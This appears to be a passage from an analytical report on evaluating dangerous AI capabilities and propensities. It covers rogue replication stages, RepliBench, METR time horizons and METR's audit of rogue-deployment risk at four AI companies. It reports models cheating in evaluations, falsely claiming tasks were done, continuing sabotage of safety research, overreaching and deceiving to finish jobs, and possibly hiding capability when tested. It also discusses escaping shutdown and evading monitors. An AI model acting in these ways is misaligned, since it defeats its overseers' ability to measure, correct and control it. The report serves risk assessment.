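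An agent may also have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent methods work 30% and 40% of the time, an agent that can try both succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58. If it can try only one, its best chance is 0.4. Murray and colleagues build this distinction into their models, but an assessor can include only the methods that somebody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can find routes that no diagram of events includes. They recommend wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. For the hotel fraud, "between 1% and 10% per attempt, by this route" is about as precise as an estimate can be.

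### Rogue replication, stage by stage

Rogue replication is when AI agents obtain computing power and run copies of themselves outside human control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed this threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It found no decisive barrier to rogue replication but gave the threat lower priority than others. Going through the stages shows why these conclusions are compatible.

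The path begins when a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, reach a machine that the developer doesn't control. An agent might escape by itself, which would take considerable hacking skill. But an outsider could also steal the weights, an employee could leak them, and some developers publish theirs. For this reason, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) doesn't require escape in its definition of the capability. An agent qualifies if it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, and install and improve itself on new systems.

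People might also make an agent replicate on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this as a separate threat from replication on an agent's own initiative, which faces additional barriers. One of those barriers is presumably motive, since nobody has given the agent the goal of copying itself.

Next, the copies have to pay for their computers. The 2023 definition mentions freelance work and cybercrime as sources of income. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a loop in which copies use their revenue to buy resources and run more copies, which earn more revenue. A small difference in earnings can decide whether the population grows or shrinks. If a copy costs £1,000 a month to run and earns £1,100, then 100 copies can pay for 110 the next month and about 314 after a year. If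 each earns £900, the population shrinks. Copies that could break into other people's computers would need less income. Earnings per copy would probably fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same jobs and victims.

To grow in number, an agent must be able to self-replicate, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as deploying a complete, working replica, including the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in, without human supervision. Doing this repeatedly on unfamiliar machines is a long task with many chances to fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR, puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take a person weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, also citing METR, reports that the time horizon of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every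 four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from an eighth of the threshold to the full threshold in a year.

The last stage is avoiding shutdown. Once copies are running in many places, there is "no single off switch", according to the same paper. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and calls measures such as shutting down servers ineffective against a system that replicates reliably. That seems too strong, because defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy if they remove copies faster than the survivors can replace them. For example, if the population grows by 10% a month and defenders remove 15% of the copies each month, it changes by a factor of 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 a month, and 1,000 copies fall to about 446 in a year.

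Their job could get harder over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies which hide better or earn more will replace the others. For this selection to work, copies that start with identical weights would first have to become different, through further training or changes to each copy's scaffolding and notes. Tests have only begun to cover this stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* introduced a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down running services to reclaim resources. An agent that copes with this scheduled clean-up may still fail to evade an investigator.

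No stage in this sequence looks impossible. Human criminals already earn money online, rent computers and hide from the authorities, and people could carry out the stages that an agent finds hardest. This is reason to doubt that any one stage would stop an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent could get through all of them.

It is reasonable to worry more about other threats. Loose copies start out with no money or legal identity, while the agents that companies deploy already have computers, accounts and permissions. An agent able to complete the whole path would also be good at planning, deception and probably hacking. Those skills also enable harms with shorter paths, which would probably appear first. The main counterargument is that if copies ever multiplied faster than people could remove them, there might be no way to reverse the harm. That may be why some institutions keep watching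 for replication, including the UK AI Security Institute, which built a set of tests for it called RepliBench.

### Cyberattack

The steps of a cyberattack are better documented. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven standard stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, sets up lasting access, controls the system remotely, and then carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing files.

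Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for the bottleneck by identifying which stages of an attack take the most resources. They combined records of real breaches with experts' estimates of the resources each stage took in past attacks. Finding a previously unknown vulnerability, for example, can take an expert months. If an agent could do it in a day, groups that lacked the resources for that stage might attempt the whole attack. The number of attackers would then rise along with the success rate, and multiplying the success rates of the steps in a single attack would leave out the additional attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that much of the evaluation work focused on exploiting vulnerabilities, while stages such as reconnaissance and staying hidden were often overlooked.

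Murray and colleagues built risk models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in 2025 raised the estimated risk above a baseline without AI, and no single factor explained the increase. The figures are uncertain, partly because nine human experts provided estimates for only one of the models, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. For the model that both estimated, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts disagreed with one another more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

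A path can be useful without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps, without assigning probabilities, how a hazard leads to an event and then to its consequences. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive skills. The map shows three things to act on: the model's capabilities, the defences of likely targets, and the damage after an attack succeeds.

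### Sabotage inside an AI company

An agent that works inside an AI company starts much closer to being able to do serious harm, because the company has already given it computing power, credentials and access to important code. It would still have to recognise an opportunity, make a damaging change that looks ordinary, get it through review, and have it take effect before anyone corrects it. Shevlane and colleagues include a version of this under cyber-offence, where a coding assistant inserts subtle bugs for later use, but situational awareness and deception matter as well.

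*Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* presents the personal view that such sabotage is a major threat from AI at roughly human level, well short of superintelligence. The short path to sabotage supports that view, since the agent doesn't have to earn money or escape.

Review is probably the bottleneck, and what the company does after catching an attempt matters as much as how often it catches one. Suppose each damaging change has a 10% chance of getting through, and the agent needs only one to succeed. If reviewers treat every change they catch as an honest mistake, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the company suspends the agent after the first attempt it catches, the chance stays at 10%.

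Sabotage could also be a step towards a larger harm. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* classifies AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*, examines whether agents could already start one inside an AI company. The attacker could be the AI, an employee or an outside hacker, and each would have different access. An employee and a hacker would also need different help from the agent.

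### Mass fraud and manipulation

The hotel fraud becomes mass fraud if an agent can repeat it cheaply. At a 6.5% success rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 65 thefts with no improvement in skill. The fraudster would then be limited by whatever is harder to multiply than email. If banks close each receiving account after five thefts, the fraudster needs 13 accounts. Making accounts harder to open may then prevent more thefts than making the agent less persuasive.

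Murray and colleagues include this kind of fraud in their phishing scenario, but they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), so they had to use tests of hacking skill as a rough guide. Writing out the path exposes gaps like this, where a capability in the middle column has no test.

Large-scale manipulation starts with similar steps, since the agent has to reach people and win their trust. But it ends in changed beliefs or votes, which are harder to count than missing payments. Shevlane and colleagues list political strategy separately from persuasion because it involves planning around many actors in a social setting. An agent might be very good at changing individual minds but not know whose minds it would need to change to affect an election. It might also lack an audience, an affordance that a person with a large following could supply.

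### Which capabilities serve several harms

The four paths overlap. The table compares them using the list by Shevlane and colleagues, with two changes. It leaves out weapons acquisition, which none of the four requires, and splits up self-proliferation, which is a whole path that includes breaking out, earning money and running other AI systems. The entries are judgements about a typical case in which the agent does most of the work.

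| Capability | Rogue replication | Cyberattack | Sabotage inside an AI company | Mass fraud or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | Needed | Needed | Needed | Useful |
| Deception | Needed | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Cyber-offence | Useful | Needed | Useful | Useful |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Useful | Useful | – | Needed |
| Situational awareness | Useful | – | Needed | – |
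| AI development | Useful | – | Needed | – |
| Earning and moving money | Needed | Useful | – | Needed for fraud |
| Installing and running models | Needed | – | Useful | – |
| Political strategy | – | – | – | Useful for manipulation |

Planning, deception and cyber-offence appear in every column, so a model that improves at them could make all four harms more likely. An assessor who studies each harm separately may see four small changes and miss their shared cause. Developers can't simply remove these capabilities, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from planning, and defenders need the cyber skills too.

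Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* somebody misuses it or it is misaligned. In the table, that means checking a column for any "needed" capability the model still lacks, then asking whether a person, another AI system or a better tool could supply it.

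## How to measure the capabilities

To find out whether a model lacks a capability, evaluators give it a task that requires the capability and measure how often it succeeds. They connect the model to scaffolding, put the agent in a sealed-off copy of a computer system, let it work up to a limit on time or spending, and score the result. They repeat the task because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. The score therefore depends on the scaffolding, the tasks and the number of attempts as well as the model. These tests measure what an agent can do when asked, so evaluators need a different kind of test to find out what it does without being asked.

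### The parts of autonomous replication

Releasing an agent to see whether it spreads would be reckless, so *RepliBench* tests the parts of replication separately. The UK AI Security Institute built the benchmark by working backward from replication and splitting the process into parts small enough to test. The benchmark covers four domains.

| Domain | What the agent must be able to do | Example of a task |
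|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Install a working copy on another machine, where the copy must do the same |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open a cloud-computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks |
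| Persistence | Keep its new computers and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

The four domains contain 20 families of tasks. The number of individual tasks is 65 in the announcement's text but 86 in a caption, with no explanation for the difference.

Of the seven models that UK AISI tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. These scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time reaches 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ is about 0.5. Pass@10 is suitable when an agent can fail nine times unnoticed, but it overstates what an agent can do when its first failure would get it shut down.

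The models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website. None could pass the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves from scratch or to get past the more realistic protections for model weights. UK AISI expected the identity-check scores to improve soon, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

UK AISI later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60%. That is a large increase, but the tests cover the parts of replication separately. An agent with a 60% success rate in each of the four domains would complete all four in a row only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), assuming one independent attempt at each. It would also have to carry its work from one part to the next. UK AISI does not claim that success at every part guarantees success at the whole.

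### How long a task an agent can finish

Long-horizon planning was useful or necessary for all four of the harms traced earlier, and METR has the best-known test of something close to it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

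METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. These people start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew it would probably be quicker.

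An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives a probability of success for a task of any length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

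A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for GPT-5, whose measured horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Testing an agent on a particular two-hour job may therefore be a better way to find out whether it can do that job than looking at its horizon.

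In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Older suite | Newer suite | Confidence interval, newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

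GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Most of the shifts in these estimates came from the change of tasks and from chance. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected an error in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, and at the fastest by a factor of 17. Anyone using the chart to estimate how long they have to prepare should try both rates.

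### From half the time to nearly always

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on the older suite is the length at which it succeeded half the time. Its 80% horizon on the same suite was only 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to work out the whole curve. If t is the length of a task, H is the 50% horizon and p is the probability of success, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × ln(H/t),

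where the slope b sets how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386/2.371 = 0.585.

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. At a 99% success rate, the odds p/(1 − p) are 99, so ln(289/t) = ln 99/0.585 = 7.86, and t is about 0.11 minutes, or 7 seconds.

| Success rate | Length of task on the fitted curve |
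|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because it extends a curve fitted mostly to much longer tasks, and the curve may not keep its shape. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring rule, a perfect agent scores 99%. The measurement would also take many runs, since an agent would have to succeed 299 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%.

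The slope still matters, because two models can rank differently at different success rates. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), gives GPT-5's horizons on the older suite as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long at 50% but barely longer at 80%. If both curves held at 99%, GPT-5 would be ahead, with a horizon of about 29 seconds.

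Which success rate to use depends on the harm. A fraudster who can send another thousand emails can do well with an agent that fails half the time, or even nine times in ten. An agent sabotaging the company it works for may get only one chance, so the 50% horizon would greatly exaggerate what it could do. That horizon would also mislead an operator deciding whether to let an agent run a payroll.

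### Where the scale runs out

A test can show the upper limit of an agent's ability only if it includes tasks the agent can't do. This became a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

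Human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. Timing a 40-hour task properly means paying several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail to complete it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the results depend on the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. It makes sense that such an error would not affect the doubling time, since it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Counting the humans'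 failed attempts, which METR's method ignores, raised horizons by 28–47%. This reanalysis is one person's forum post, and it leaves open whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

METR needed new tasks, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Abilities such as coding continued to grow exponentially. A single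 time horizon can't represent both findings, and the difference matters for harm because some attacks are mostly coding and others depend on judging people.

### Breaking into a network

A cyber range is a practice network that an agent can attack without hurting anyone. It can test whether an agent can carry out a whole sequence of steps, whereas RepliBench tests steps separately. The UK AI Security Institute's range requires an agent to complete 32 steps in order. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later round.

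Three successes in ten runs doesn't establish a success rate of 30%. Suppose the true rate is p. By the usual 95% standard, p is compatible with the result if 0.3 lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and the standard error for ten runs is √(p(1 − p)/10). The limits are the values of p that satisfy

(0.3 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/10.

The two solutions are p = 0.108 and p = 0.603, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the same calculation gives 31% to 83%.

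The two ranges overlap a good deal, so the apparent doubling may be partly luck. If the nine successes were split at random between the two sets of ten runs, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. More runs would settle the question, though long runs are expensive. The difference hardly matters for most preparation, since an attacker who fails can often try again. It matters more that the agent completed all 32 steps at least once, which shows that no step is beyond it in that setting.

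### Persuading people

A computer can check whether an agent has reached a protected file, but testing persuasion takes human subjects. RepliBench instead has models ask simulated people for money, with some success. Simulated people may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and it's difficult to say which without a comparison.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than stated opinions, because people can easily tell a researcher they've changed their minds when they haven't. A result like this could help fill the gap in tests of social engineering, at least for the step where the hotel's employee replies.

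The study covers less of the step where the hotel approves the payment. People in a study have agreed to listen, and many already approve of giving to charity. A clerk with a suspicious invoice has reasons to refuse, and perhaps a rule that requires a phone call. The result is good evidence about persuasiveness in conversation but weak evidence about how often a fraud would succeed.

### Speeding up AI research

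AI agents that can do AI research can make other capabilities improve sooner, so laboratories have started to measure this ability in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

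Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports OpenAI's caution that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. More research activity doesn't prove faster scientific progress either.

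METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

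Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of 1.9 times. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up, to allow for more than statistical noise. The speed-up may be overstated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

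In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported a far larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make a company faster by the same amount. Suppose, for example, that half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its old time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast.

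Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. That's a reasonable argument for secrecy about methods, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. That is some reason to trust METR, but a second team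 reaching the same number from the same data would be a stronger reason to trust the result.

### Why a score can be too low

Models often score below their full ability because of weak scaffolding. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and it can make a large difference. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes an extreme case on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised set-up and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, since every model gets the same help. The higher score is more relevant to assessing potential harm, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the set-up that works best.

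The effect of scaffolding can also differ from model to model. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of that may be noise, although o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. An evaluator who tunes the scaffolding for one model and reuses it for another may underrate the second model.

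Some models don't try to complete the tasks they are tested on. UK AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, stop early despite instructions, or skip a part that seemed ethically dubious. A refusal is welcome in a product, but in a capability test it looks the same as inability unless someone reads the record of the run. Someone who removes the model's refusal training, or words the request more innocently, may find that the model can do the task.

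Testing an agent too few times can also miss a capability. An agent that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will fail all ten test runs 90% of the time, but a criminal who can make hundreds of attempts could still use it.

### Why a score can be too high

METR acknowledges that its test tasks differ from real-world tasks in several ways, which Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores the test tasks, so they leave little room for judgement. No other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have severe consequences. An agent attacking a guarded network, by contrast, would face people trying to stop it, and a single mistake could expose it.

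Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers on a large scale or cause disasters. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels, and a model that can't do the tidy version of a task is unlikely to do the messy one. But the criticism is a good reason not to assume that a horizon measured on the test will hold in the real world, and so is METR's finding that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program check it.

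Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with real work at OpenAI and Google and finds that horizons are much shorter on real work and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's own figures also suggest a gap. Its agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably a few hours at most. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on its benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

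The gap between test results and real-world performance probably varies across the steps needed to cause harm. Clean tests are likely to be a better guide to whether an agent can write working attack software than to whether it can keep up an impersonation for three weeks. Writing the software resembles a benchmark task because the software either runs or it doesn't, while keeping up an impersonation is much messier.

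### When a score can't be read

Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software and people to look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. There is no obviously right way to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at five-hour tasks, with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if they are excluded.

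| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon, using the slope of 0.585 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 5 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | 12 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 21 hours |

The same behaviour gives horizons that differ by a factor of more than four, depending on how the cheating runs are scored. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting them as successes rewards the agent for something other than the task, although finding a way around a check is a useful skill for an attacker. An evaluator who publishes one of the three horizons should publish all three.

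It is harder to correct for models recognizing that they are being tested. UK AISI found models that noticed they were in a simulated environment and then refused to do the task. Those models revealed what they had noticed, but a model could also notice and quietly do worse or behave unusually well, and the result would look like an ordinary failure or success. More realistic tests help, but they cost more and get closer to the dangerous thing they are supposed to simulate.

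When a model solves nearly every task in a test, even an accurate score gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on tasks that the test doesn't contain. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to record a result of "at least 16 hours" as 16 hours.

### What a low score can rule out

If a path to harm requires a task, a model's failure at that task is useful evidence that it can't follow the path. UK AISI argues that a model that can't perform all of RepliBench's tasks likely can't replicate autonomously, "under the model we are considering". As with any step in a path to harm, this argument fails if a human accomplice helps with the failed task or there is another way around it.

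A few failed runs are not enough to show that an agent can't do a task. An agent that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Good evidence of inability requires many runs, strong scaffolding, and a record showing that the model tried. It also helps to know how the agent failed. An agent that does everything except the last command needs only a minor upgrade to succeed, while one that never understands the task is probably much further off.

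Even a reliable finding that a model can't do a task is weak evidence about what it will be able to do a year later. People can add better tools to a model long after its developer has tested it, and the developer can't withdraw a model whose weights have been published. A low score is best reported with the date, the exact model version and the test conditions, and a major modification is a reason to test again.

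## How to test whether agents overstep, and what their surroundings allow

In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended practice network in every run they completed. The evaluators had asked them to do so. The result doesn't show whether either model would attack a network that its operator had placed off limits (its propensity) or could reach one (its affordances).

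### Why capability scores don't settle the risk

Suppose one agent succeeds at an attack 90% of the time but tries it unprompted only once in 100,000 jobs. A second agent succeeds 30% of the time but tries it unprompted once in 1,000 jobs. Over a million jobs, the first agent makes 10 attempts and succeeds 9 times, while the second makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 300 times. A buyer who compared only their capability scores would wrongly conclude that the first agent was the greater risk.

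The propensity to overstep doesn't simply rise with capability either. UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking skill, but no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them, including their alignment training.

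UK AISI also tested whether four of Anthropic's models would continue attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the four, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7, which replaced Opus 4.6, never did. UK AISI advises caution about these figures because the tests covered only some kinds of misaligned behaviour and the models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

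### How a test of conduct works

To measure propensity, an evaluator gives the agent an ordinary job that includes an obstacle or a temptation, and counts how often the agent oversteps. For example, a hotel's purchasing agent might be told to order 40 chairs for £4,000 when the cheapest 40 cost £6,000. The agent should report that the budget is too small. Opening a credit account in the hotel's name would be overstepping.

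The evaluator could run this job 100 times, then run it another 100 times with one added sentence telling the agent not to come back until it has ordered the chairs. If the number of credit accounts rises from 2 to 15, the pressure probably caused the increase. In a third round, the evaluator could block the lender's website to measure the effect of the surroundings. The number of accounts would fall to zero, but the agent might be just as inclined to open one as before.

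*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that differ in the motivation for the research the model is helping with, the type of activity, whether the model faces replacement, and how much autonomy it has. Varying these features shows whether a behaviour depends on one peculiar set-up.

The main difficulty, as in capability tests, is that models may recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). To reduce this problem, UK AISI built scaffolding that imitates a realistic workplace. Souly reports that none of the tested models could reliably tell the resulting records from real ones. This check is useful but has to be repeated for each new model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, thezvi notes much higher evaluation awareness than before. In one passage of reasoning, Argon rejected a hack because it would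 "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An agent that behaves well for that reason might behave differently when it doesn't expect its actions to be published.

### METR's inspection of four AI companies

The widest study so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assesses whether agents working inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment. It combines evidence on the agents' conduct, capabilities and surroundings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

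Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company on what private information to release, and then wrote the public report. It assessed whole companies because models can do a great deal of work internally before they are released, or without ever being released.

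METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts its findings into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of what their agents did. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent. Running a rogue deployment requires all three, so a long time horizon on software tasks would overstate an agent's ability to do it.

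To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection). Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment.

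These findings fit a small rogue deployment better than a lasting one. An agent trying to finish a job might start extra copies of itself without permission, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them running once the job was done.

An agent's opportunity to overstep depends partly on whether anyone can see what it is planning. The most advanced models wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language on hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses that a skilled person could exploit. METR learned this partly from a researcher who, according to 80,000 Hours, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. METR still judged that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because a model would have to plan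 in text that the monitors could read.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its conclusions apply to early 2026, before the release of the models in the tests described below.

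The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could redact private information, though, and METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew.

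### 122 runs with an open internet connection

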